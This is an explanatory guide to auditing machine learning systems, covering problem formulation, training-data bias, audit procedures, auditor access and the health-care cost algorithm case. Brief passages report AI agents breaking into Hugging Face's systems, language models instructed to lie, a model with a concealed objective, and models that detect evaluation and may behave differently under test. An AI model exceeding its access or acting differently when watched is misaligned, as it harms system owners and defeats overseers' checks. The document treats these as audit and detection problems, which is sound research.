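# Auditing machine learning systems beyond the code: problem formulation, training data, outcomes and legal compliance

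## What an audit of a machine learning system examines besides its code

An algorithmic audit is an examination of an algorithmic system against a stated standard. The auditor gathers evidence and reports whether the system meets the standard or how it falls short. Employers, hospitals, banks, courts and online platforms use such systems to rank and sort people, and academics, journalists, regulators and consulting firms have been auditing them since about 2010. Many of the systems rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its rule for making predictions from past examples instead of following a rule a programmer wrote. Their source code is therefore a poor guide to their behaviour. To find out what such a system does, and to whom, an auditor has to examine what its makers built it to predict, the examples it learned from, its results for different people and what its users do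 with those results.

### From a goal to new data

Suppose a company wants a model to rank a thousand applicants for a sales job. The hiring manager may say the company wants "good workers", but the model needs a target that can be measured from the company's records. The ideal target is how well each applicant would do the job. The actual target is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict, such as the rating that managers gave each past employee after a year. The choice of actual target can strongly affect who gets hired. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a police force. If the force picks arrests as its target, the model will favour applicants likely to make many arrests over those who would get on well with residents, and the force will hire more of them.

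The audit next examines the training data, which might be a spreadsheet with one row for each past employee. One column holds the managers' ratings. Each rating is a label, the recorded answer attached to a training example. The other columns hold features, the information the model receives as input, such as years of experience, college and test scores. Someone chose which employees to include and which facts to record about them.

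Several of these columns are proxies, measured variables that stand in for something else. The rating stands in for performance, and the college perhaps for skill. A home address can stand in for race in a segregated city, even if no one meant it to. Race, like sex and disability, is a protected attribute, which means the law restricts treating people differently based on it.

The builders then train the model. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that this involves two programs, which people tend to confuse. The "trainer" searches the spreadsheet for the combination of features that best reproduces the labels. It produces the "screener", which is the model itself and takes one applicant's features and returns a score. If *A* is the trainer and *D* is the dataset with its chosen labels and features, the model is *f* = *A*(*D*), and an applicant with features *x* gets the score *f*(*x*). Builders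 hold back some data to check the result. In a lending example from *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), a team with 1,000 records might train on 600, use 100 to choose between versions of the model and keep 300 for the final test.

People decide how to use the model's scores. Someone decides that the top fifty applicants get an interview, and recruiters may overrule the ranking in some cases. The company hires a few people, their managers rate them a year later, and those ratings become training data for the next version of the model. The company has no ratings for the applicants it turned away, so the new data describe only people selected by the old model and the recruiters.

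### The same code on different data

One of the simplest possible training programs groups past employees who share a feature, averages the ratings in each group, and assigns each new applicant the average of the matching group. Real training programs are more elaborate, but Kleinberg and colleagues describe them as doing something close to this.

Suppose two firms buy the program. At firm A, past employees with a career gap of a year or more have an average rating of 3.9 out of 5, and the rest average 3.6. At firm B, some managers rate people lower for such gaps, and the averages are 3.1 for those with a gap and 3.7 for the rest. The program puts applicants with a gap at the top of the list at firm A and at the bottom at firm B, though the code is identical. If more women than men in the applicant pool have taken long leave, firm B's model will also rank women lower on average, even if neither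 the program nor the spreadsheet records anyone's sex.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Auditing Algorithms* that an auditor of an online platform will not find a line of code that tests for race and then discriminates, and that harmful discrimination may be a property of an algorithm and its data together. As evidence, they cited Reddit, a discussion site that had published most of its ranking code. Expert programmers publicly disagreed about what the code did, and the people investigating it ended up feeding in data to see what came out.

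Kleinberg and colleagues call it mathematically impossible to determine what an algorithm will do by reading its code, which is right about programs in general but too strong for many hiring models. An analyst can predict fairly well what a model will do if it only adds up a few dozen weighted features. But the analyst needs the trained model to see the weights, because they are learned from the data and are not in the training code.

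### What a code review can and cannot find

An auditor can still find problems by reading the code. Some are bugs, such as a step that rescales test scores for one office but not another. Others are data leakage, where test records get into the training set or a feature contains information that won't be available when the decision is made, such as an exit interview. The code can also reveal forbidden inputs, such as a column for sex, or a hidden instruction that lowers every woman's score.

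In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) audited a screening tool that the start-up pymetrics sold to employers. The tool scored job seekers on how they played twelve short psychological games. The company said it deployed only models that satisfied the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which the least successful group's pass rate should be at least 0.8 times that of the most successful group. The auditors examined the source code and data, and also whether a careless or malicious employee could get round the checks. They found that the software did what the company said and that its safeguards were adequate. Four of the paper's eight authors worked at pymetrics, though the university team reports that the company neither wrote nor altered the audit's methods or results.

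The finding is useful, but it covers only the company's tests before deployment, not what happened once real applicants used the tool. The company trained each model to recognise people who played like the employer's own high performers, typically 50 to 100 people whom the employer had helped to identify. If an employer's idea of a high performer is skewed, correct code will reproduce the skew as far as the four-fifths check allows.

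Reading the code also does not reveal which inputs act as proxies. Deleting the column for race does not remove the information, because the training program will use whichever correlated features improve the model's predictions. An auditor who sees "high school attended" among the inputs cannot tell from that alone whether the school itself affects performance or is only correlated with something that does. The code also does not show whether the ratings were fair, who is missing from the spreadsheet, or whether recruiters follow the ranking.

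Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor take the company's target, features and training data, run its own training procedure and compare the resulting model with the company's. If the auditor's model predicts much better, the company's builders either did a poor job or tampered with something. This comparison is possible only if the company has stored all those components, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store them.

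### Where bias can enter

Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm, from the data to the system's use. The list below groups two of them under modelling because both concern how builders construct and optimise the model.

- **History:** the data describe the world accurately, and that world was unequal.
- **Sampling:** some people are scarce in the data, or the data come from a different population than the one the model will serve.
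- **Measurement:** a label or feature is a poor proxy, or a poorer one for some groups than for others.
- **Modelling:** one model covers groups that need different treatment, or the training objective gives up accuracy on rare cases.
- **Evaluation:** the test data or the chosen metric hide failures in part of the population.
- **Use:** people apply the output to a purpose, or in a manner, that the builders never tested.

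These problems overlap in practice, but telling them apart matters because they have different remedies. Suresh and Guttag show this with a hypothetical example. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She collects more records of female patients, and the model improves because the problem was in the sampling. Her co-worker, who is hiring laboratory technicians, finds that his model rates women as less suitable. He also collects more records of women, but nothing changes because his labels are human ratings that already disadvantaged women, and the new records contain the same error.

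### Audits, benchmark tests and impact assessments

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its explicit or implicit aim. A benchmark test, by contrast, scores a model on a shared dataset so that developers can compare it with other models. Under their definition of an audit, they excluded papers that study fairness in the abstract or on models the researchers had built for the study, and still counted 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022. They accept tests of an open-source substitute when the product itself is closed, as when auditors of the exam-monitoring software Proctorio tested OpenCV, the open-source library it uses.

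An impact assessment is usually done before a system goes into use. *Examining the Black Box* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2020) describes a risk assessment done at that stage by the people who build or commission the system, and an evaluation of its effects on society that researchers or policymakers may do afterwards. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits from assessments by their results. An assurance audit must end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that others can act on, while an assessment produces an open-ended list of risks.

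For the sales job, a benchmark test would measure how well the model predicts ratings on a public set of applications. An impact assessment would identify who could lose out if the company adopted it. An audit might test whether the tool, as this company uses it, selects women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men. Passing would show only that the tool met that standard. A hiring tool can pass in aggregate while screening out Black and Asian candidates for specific roles, according to a Stanford study that the trade magazine HRD reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

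Audits also differ in who does them. A company's own staff carry out an internal audit, and under Birhane and colleagues' definition they must work separately from the engineers who built the system. In a cooperative audit, outside experts examine the system with the company's consent and see material that outsiders don't normally get, as at pymetrics. Academics, journalists or campaign groups carry out uninvited external audits. They have no contract with the company and often have only black-box access, which is limited to the system's inputs and outputs.

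Auditors with more access to a system are usually less independent. Insiders can read internal documents, but doubts about their independence remain, while outsiders may have only public data, as *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) explains. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Outsider Oversight* that conflicts of interest can compromise third-party audits too.

Audit terms vary in meaning, so readers should check how each report uses them. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", even an outside firm. Lam and colleagues would call the same firm "external" if it is subject to strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that a law that requires an "audit" may mean a self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data.

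### Origins

The method predates machine learning. Activists in the 1940s visited housing providers to see whether they treated people of colour equally, according to *AI Auditing*, a university lecture by Head and Metaxa. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development turned the idea into a research design called the audit study, in which testers who differ in race but match in other respects apply for the same home, and researchers compare what happens. Others used it to study car dealers and employers. In the best-known case, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements with fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

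In the textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan interpret such experiments as tests of blindness, meaning whether the decision-maker uses the protected attribute directly. Tests of software have the same limitation. A ranking model that never receives the applicant's name will pass a name-swapping test but may still score people lower because of their neighbourhood.

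Sandvig and colleagues proposed in 2014 to apply the audit study to internet platforms. They gave the example of SABRE, the reservation system in which American Airlines ranked its own flights higher on travel agents' screens until regulators required it to disclose its sorting criteria in 1984. They argued that disclosure alone was no longer enough and described five audit designs: reading the code, surveying users, scraping results with a program, creating fake accounts ("sock puppets") and recruiting real people to run tests. They favoured recruiting people, largely because US computer-crime law seemed to forbid scraping and fake accounts. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited US district court rulings that testing a platform for discrimination does not break that law, even if it violates the platform's terms of service.

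Most of those designs treat the system as a closed box, as did many of the audits that established the field, including *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of commercial face analysis. Later work examined the process behind the system. The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguished the "bias audit", a narrow test of one hypothesis, from the "regulatory inspection", which should also examine the organisation and the human behaviour around the system. Birhane and colleagues found studies that audit datasets themselves, and others that start from the people affected, such as workshops with families and front-line staff about child-welfare algorithms.

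*How to (partially) evaluate automated decision systems* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2018) derives three questions for auditors from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's textbook definition of machine learning: what task is the system actually learning, how do its data represent experience, and by what measure do its builders judge performance? To answer them, an auditor would ideally have the data, the source code, internal documents and interviews with the developers. None of the case studies reviewed in the paper had close to that level of access.

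## Setting the questions, the standard and the access

Auditors rarely get everything that Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik would like them to have, so they must work out what evidence they need before negotiating for it. The negotiation goes better if they can say exactly which system they are examining, what standard it should meet and why each requested record matters. Uninvited auditors have nobody to negotiate with, but they need the same plan to know which outputs to collect.

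### Drawing up the plan

In the sales-job example, "the hiring tool" could mean the model, the system or the process. Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* distinguishes the three. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned the checklist, but the views in it are Galdon Clavell's own. The model is the trained algorithm that scores applicants. The system is all the technology around it, including the software that extracts facts from CVs and the screen on which recruiters see the ranking. The process runs from the arrival of an application to the use of the final decision, including the fifty-interview cut-off and the recruiters' overrides. An auditor who tests only the model could clear a tool whose screen hides half the good candidates. The audit plan should therefore name the model version, the software around it, the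 decision it feeds, and the offices and dates covered.

The standard can come from a law, such as New York City's on automated hiring tools, from a policy or from the developer's own claims. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) used companies' published AI principles because they had no more formal standard, and they acknowledge the criticism that such principles are vague. They also expect engineers to ask how close to parity a model's performance for different groups must be, but they don't specify a number. Developers' claims are often easier to test, such as pymetrics' claim that its models satisfied the four-fifths rule, but companies tend to claim what they expect to achieve.

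Whatever the source of the standard, the auditor should turn it into a question with a threshold before seeing any results, because an auditor who picks the threshold afterwards can nearly always find one that the system passes. For example, "Is the tool fair to women?" might become "Between January and June, did the company invite women to interview at no less than 0.8 times the rate for men?"

To answer that question, the auditor needs a log of every applicant, including those the company rejected, with each applicant's sex and whether they got an interview. If the company never recorded sex, the auditor has to explain in the plan how they will estimate it. To find out whether managers' ratings measure good sales work, the auditor needs different evidence, such as the rating form, its instructions and interviews with the managers. Listing the evidence for each question also shows what the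 auditor couldn't work out if the company refused to provide some of it. For instance, the auditor can't calculate a selection rate without records of the rejected applicants.

The auditor also has to settle questions of independence and publication. Raji and colleagues concede that employees who audit their own company share its interests, and warn that such audits can become reputation management. Outside auditors have a similar problem if they also give advice. Galdon Clavell expects them to propose remedies, monitor the results and report on them, which financial auditors do not do. Clients may find this more useful than a verdict alone, but at the next audit the same firm would be judging its own advice. A company that wants a credible follow-up could hire a different auditor.

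Galdon Clavell says an audit should always result in a public document, but companies often want a say in what goes into it. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms. Three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions the parties had agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. Readers need to know about terms like these, even though they don't make the findings wrong. An agreement should record who chose the questions and what the company may redact, and let the auditor list every request the company refused.

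### Three procedures

Auditors can follow a published procedure instead of inventing their own. One example is SMACTR, named after its five stages, which Raji and colleagues wrote for employees who examine a product before launch.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the product's purpose and likely effects, with little use of the system itself | The auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment; the product team supplies its requirements and a statement of principles |
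| Mapping | Interview engineers, trace who decided what and begin a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved, map of the system, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Check that the development records exist | The auditors fill in a checklist; the product team supplies model cards and datasheets |
| Testing | Try inputs chosen to provoke the failures on the list | Test results and a chart that ranks risks by likelihood and severity |
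| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage | Final risk analysis, remediation plan written jointly with engineers, design history file, summary report |

A model card describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet describes how a dataset was collected. The list of possible failures comes from safety engineering, where it is called failure modes and effects analysis. Aircraft designers, for example, use it to foresee and prevent design failures.

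Some of the records often don't exist. According to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, auditors may be able to make the product team write the missing ones, or write them on their own. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) quotes Power, a scholar of auditing, who described an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". The auditor should still note when each document was written, because people explain old choices in light of what happened later, which makes documents written for the audit weaker evidence than those written when the choices were made.

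Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented clients. One wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles. In the mapping stage, the auditors realise that the booth may fail autistic people and people from cultures where smiling for photographs is less usual. The datasheet shows that 77.8% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. The auditors might recommend more varied data and a smile trigger that stays off until the customer turns it on. The other client wants to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger, so the audit might end with the project being cancelled. Because the clients are invented, the examples show how the documents fit together but not whether a company would listen to its auditors close to a launch.

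Galdon Clavell's checklist also starts with a model card, but its card is much longer and ties many entries to articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The auditor links to each document that should exist, such as a data protection impact assessment, or records why it is missing. The system map comes next and places the model within the wider system and process. The auditor then works through eight "moments" at which bias can enter, following a chain from the world to the data, the sample, the variables, the predictions and the decisions, which change the world again. In the hiring example, the company turns a year's work into a single rating at the step from sample to variables, and recruiters may trust the ranking too much at the step from predictions to decisions.

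An inspector may not have time to examine every moment. The minimum is to define the protected groups, test the outputs, examine the training data and calculate fairness measures, starting with the difference and the ratio between two groups' rates. Galdon Clavell adds an optional adversarial audit, in which the auditor collects results from the live system with methods such as scraping and fake accounts. The auditor writes an internal report, a public report and periodic follow-ups. The public report must propose how often to do the follow-ups and what they should measure.

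Galdon Clavell's procedure starts from an existing system and, by the author's own account, does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist, although the checklist does include a question about whether the organisation compared AI with other options. Raji and colleagues' auditors can raise that question before launch, when the system is still easy to cancel. Another weakness of Galdon Clavell's procedure is that most of its questions are yes/no. Raji and colleagues advise against such questions because they encourage box-ticking, and suggest having engineers describe how they assessed a risk. For example, one of Galdon Clavell's yes/no questions is whether anyone has verified that the training data were free of bias, and an auditor can conclude very little from a "yes" without seeing the test.

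The third procedure comes from the national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK, which published a white paper on machine learning in 2020. According to Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, the German office's summary, it contains a catalogue of risks and suggested tests and a tool that builds a questionnaire for each audit. These offices audit both how well government agencies spend money and whether they obey the law, and many of their questions concern management. Beckstrom's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* suggests asking whether the agency had a clear goal and whether anyone can maintain the model once the consultants leave. NAO's *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, from the British office, warns that developers often pursue a numerical performance score at the expense of fairness and legal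 compliance, and that the officials responsible for the decision may never explain their needs to the developers. The five offices have also worked with Brazil's audit office on NAO's *AI auditing tool*, a catalogue that covers topics from governance to the monitoring of live systems.

The *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, from Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, combines questions from the white paper with a Dutch framework and adds a score. Auditors rate each answer low, medium or high, which counts as 0, 0.5 or 1, and express the total for each ethical principle as a percentage. If five equal-treatment questions apply to a system, an agency rated high on four and low on the fifth, about whether the data and model discriminate, would score 80%. Riksrevisjonen calls the result an "activity level" and accepts that a low one may be enough for some systems, so the score does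 not measure fairness. The office applied the questions to AI systems in central government, and its report *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* concludes that agencies observe the ethical principles "to varying degrees".

Neither Raji and colleagues, Galdon Clavell nor Riksrevisjonen's question list sets a pass mark for unequal results. The auditor has to bring one.

### Kinds of access

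Auditors with black-box access usually work through an API, an interface that lets programs query the model. A company can also reveal the raw score behind each yes-or-no decision, or the activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes in its hidden layers. An auditor who has the weights can run a copy of the model independently. The company can also give auditors access to its training data, documents and staff.

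More access of one kind does not always make up for a lack of another. To find out why the employer chose managers' ratings as the target, the auditor needs to read old emails and talk to the people who wrote them, and the model's weights would not help. Outsiders often get neither kind of access, since companies tend to treat training data and model internals as trade secrets. They have some reason to worry about leaks, since Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary API access to extract training data and to train rival models on the outputs.

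### How much access, and how many queries

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much each resource helps an auditor. They trained a second neural network, which they call a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model's internals the probe could see, how many queries it could make and how many parameters, or weights, it had. They used the number of parameters as their measure of computing power.

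The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 0]|

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for a person with features *x*, *A* is the person's group and E is the average. If a model predicts yes for 50% of one group and 38% of the other, the gap is 0.12.

A probe can learn this task only from many models whose gaps the researchers already know. They therefore trained 1,650 small classifiers, each on 5,000 records from its own artificial population. Each record had five input features, one of which marked the group. To get a wide range of gaps, they penalised unequal predictions when training some classifiers and rewarded them when training others. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested it on 253 that they had held out. The probe used between 4 and 100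 queries for each estimate and had between 500 and 200,000 parameters.

Access to more of the model's internals reduced the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least about 10,000 parameters. This pattern makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs to estimate it.

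Ordinary sampling theory also suggests that more queries help. If a model says yes to about 40% of people and an auditor averages 50 answers from each group, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.10, nearly as large as the gap in the example above. With 5,000 answers from each group, it falls to about 0.01. But averaging answers takes almost no computing power, so the benefit of more queries may be particular to this method rather than true of fairness audits in general.

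In the second task, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this task. To make the false answers hard to spot, they used the response to the most similar input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

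With only yes/no predictions, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the one nearest the input raised it by another 0.05. The total was about 0.7, averaged over all query budgets and probe sizes, so the probe still missed many false answers even with access to every layer. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

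The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. In the training examples, the model had instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. Without access to hidden layers, 3,000 transcripts gave an average AUROC of 0.90. With access to the hidden layer nearest the output, 100 transcripts gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. But on kinds of lies absent from the training examples, the best-equipped probes' average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67, and more transcripts sometimes made detection worse. This is a serious problem for a real audit, because the auditor won't know in advance what kind of lie to look for.

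Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, queries and computing power together for each type of audit, and that auditors can sometimes use more of one to make up for less of another. This seems right for fairness estimates, where an auditor who cannot see inside the hiring model might reasonably make several thousand more queries instead. In the second task, however, no number of queries made up for seeing only yes-or-no answers.

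The audits were simulations in which the researchers, unlike real auditors, knew the correct answer for every model. The small classifiers were much simpler than many commercial models. Some choices make the probes look better than they might be in practice. For example, the charts of trade-offs between resources plot the best of 64 runs on the test data. Another method might get more out of the same resources, so a poor result does not prove a task impossible. The experiments did not test access beyond activations, such as access to weights, training data, documents or staff.

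*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that deeper access helps auditors. In its auditing game, teams looked for an objective concealed in a language model. Goyal and colleagues report that the teams with the weights and training data found it, and the team with only API access did not. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the comparison does not show which mattered more.

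### Checking for manipulated evidence

A company can pass an audit without changing its model if it controls what the auditor sees. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for the sales job, and the company interviews 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 24%, an impact ratio of 0.6. The auditor asks for 500 records. The company sends genuine records for 250 men, 100 of whom it interviewed, and 250 women, 85 of whom it interviewed. The sample has the same gender balance as the applicant pool, but the women's selection rate is now 34% and the impact ratio is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule.

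The auditor can catch this by comparing the sample with a source that the company did not prepare for the audit, such as the recruiters' calendars. If the calendars show that 120 of the 500 women had interviews, a random sample of 250 women should include about 60 of them, and 85 is more than five standard deviations above that. It is better still for the auditor to choose the sample, by taking the complete list of application numbers, picking some at random and watching an employee export those records from the live database. Gaps in the numbering may point to deleted records.

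Auditors will find it harder to spot when a company has supplied only a selection of its training data. Galdon Clavell's checklist includes a question on whether the organisation has a policy of keeping a sample of the training data for auditors. The retraining test that Kleinberg and colleagues propose can also help, since a model retrained on the supplied data should behave much like the company's own.

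The company could also supply a different model from the one it uses, or recognise the auditor's account and send the auditor's queries to a better-behaved version. Galdon Clavell proposes that the auditor check the version history and look for a digital signature covering the code and accompanying files. The signature can show that nobody has altered the files since they were signed, but not that the company's servers are running them. To test that, the auditor can take applications that the live system scored last month and run them through the supplied model. If the model has no random element, the scores should match, and the company should have to explain any that don't.

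A determined company could doctor the logs as well, so the auditor needs some results from outside the company's control. These might be scores that real users have kept, or the outcomes of test applications sent without warning from ordinary accounts. Galdon Clavell recommends adversarial audits partly to verify that the company's information is complete and accurate. Surprise tests are also useful for language models, which, as Goyal and colleagues note, increasingly detect when they are being evaluated. Such a model may behave differently under test even if the company is honest.

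The auditor should have the right to make these checks written into the original agreement. A company that has promised only "a copy of the model" can refuse access to the live system.

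## Checking whether the model predicts the right thing

Once an auditor has genuine records and the real model, the first thing to check is the model's target, meaning what it was trained to predict. Accuracy tests cannot reveal a badly chosen target, because builders usually take the test labels from the same records as the training labels. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, point out that if both sets of labels are wrong in the same way, nobody can see when the model makes a mistake. For example, a hiring model trained on unfair ratings will score well for predicting more unfair ratings.

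To make this check, the auditor writes down the ideal target and the actual target, works out who or what makes them differ, and then looks for the difference in data.

### Writing down both targets

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) describes how the first two steps might go at a health-care organisation. Someone asks the head of a medical team what the team's "risk engine" predicts, and the answer is "risk". The developer's promotional material gives the actual target, which is the cost of each patient's care over the next year. The auditor should record the target as a named variable in a named dataset over a stated period, because words like "risk" and "quality" can mean almost anything.

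To find the ideal target, the auditor asks which decision the score informs. Here the team uses it to choose patients for a programme of extra help, so the ideal target is a need for care that extra help could meet. The decision also determines which errors matter most. Places in the programme are limited, so giving one to someone who doesn't need it may deny it to someone who does. In an emergency department, where nurses use a score to decide whom doctors see first, a quick look at a healthy patient does little harm, but a missed emergency may be fatal. An auditor there should concentrate on the emergencies that the score misses.

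For the third step, the playbook recommends a table with a row for each algorithm. These rows are adapted from its health-care examples:

| Purpose of the score | Ideal target | Actual target | What makes them differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients for extra help | Need for care | Total cost of care | The health system spends less on Black patients with the same needs |
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating of urgency and the resources the patient will probably use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
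| Clinic scheduling | Patient chooses not to come | Patient does not come | Some patients face more barriers to getting there |
| Preventive care | Start of a disease | A diagnosis code on an insurance record | Doctors and hospitals differ in what they diagnose and bill |
| Grading knee X-rays | Severity of arthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees | Radiologists miss causes of pain that affect underserved patients |

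A British welfare system had a similar problem. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish from a claim. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim as a stand-in for fraud, so honest mistakes counted as fraud too. Journalists later reported that the system made more errors for some groups than others, including groups defined by age and disability.

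Coston does not show that the label caused those disparities, but it could have. Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants each include 20 people who commit fraud. Another 20 people in the first group make honest mistakes, as do another 60 in the second, whose forms are more complicated. A model that predicts inaccuracies correctly will give the first group an average risk of 4% and the second 8%, though fraud is equally common in both. An auditor could test for this by taking a random sample of inaccurate claims from each group and having experienced investigators judge, without seeing the scores, which inaccuracies were deliberate.

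### How teams settle on a target

A project's official description may contain only the last of several targets. Passi and Barocas studied how this happens at an American company they call DataVector, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017. A subsidiary, "CarCorp", collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

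The business team defined a good lead as someone the dealer could lend to. Dealers had different lending rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve a loan. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The team turned to credit scores, but it had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, such as 476–525, that varied between suppliers. Market research and word of mouth suggested that people with scores above 500 had a much better chance of getting a loan, so the task became predicting who was above 500. The models did little better than chance on people near that cutoff, and the company halted the project.

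By the end, the team was using a credit score above 500 as a proxy for a dealer's decision, which was a proxy for whether a person could get a loan, which was a proxy for the quality of the lead. The team made each substitution for a practical reason, usually a lack of data, and never explicitly debated the ethics of any of them, although the choice would have affected borrowers. The matching version would have sent most people to some dealer, but the model would have copied the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. With the credit-score version, people below 500 might have reached no dealer, though dealers might have considered some borrowers they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas don't think it's obvious which version is fairer.

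This was one project, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in others at the company. An auditor can look for the same series of compromises by requesting meeting notes and abandoned versions of the dataset, and by asking what the team wanted at each step and why it settled for less. Interviews alone may not reveal these compromises. A CarCorp analyst blamed the project's failure on the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another, as if that had been the goal from the start.

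### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced the same problem, because they cannot observe depression or intelligence directly and have to infer them from answers to questions. They call the thing they want to measure a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure, or in this case a model's prediction, captures the construct it is meant to capture. It has several parts, and an auditor could apply three of them to the managers' ratings in the sales-job example:

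- **Content validity** is whether the measure covers the whole construct. Ratings that reflect only monthly sales leave out whether customers come back.
- **Convergent validity** is whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. Highly rated employees should also tend to win more repeat orders.
- **Discriminant validity** is whether the measure stays distinct from things it should not capture, such as how much the manager likes the employee.

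External validity, which is whether a result holds for people outside the data, is a separate question. A rating could measure sales work well in one office and poorly in another.

Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, expresses label bias in symbols. Let *Y*\* be the ideal target and *Ỹ* the label. The label can be right on average across everyone, so that E[*Ỹ*] = E[*Y*\*], and still be too low for one group and too high for another:

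E[*Ỹ* − *Y*\* | group 1] < 0 < E[*Ỹ* − *Y*\* | group 2]

An auditor can't calculate these averages directly because the dataset has no column for *Y*\*. But the auditor can collect several other measures of the construct, each imperfect in a different way, and check whether they support the same conclusion.

### The health-care algorithm study

The best-known audit of this kind examined a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) had access to the algorithm's scores, inputs and label, as well as the patients' later health records, a combination outsiders rarely get.

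The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. All had insurance. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the current year. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

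The researchers tested calibration. A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome in both:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white]

Here *R* is the score and *Y* is the outcome. The result of the test depends on which outcome the auditor picks. With cost as the outcome, the algorithm did well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

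The model predicted illness poorly. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Medical measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. These measurements are a useful check because a count of conditions depends on diagnosis, and people who rarely see a doctor receive few diagnoses. They only partly solve this problem, because a clinic can't measure people who never visit.

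The reason was unequal spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including poor transport, too little time for appointments because of jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted cost accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were.

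An auditor who compared only average scores might have missed this and concluded that the algorithm slightly favoured Black patients. Black patients in the sample were sicker overall, and their average score was at the 52nd percentile, against the 50th for white patients.

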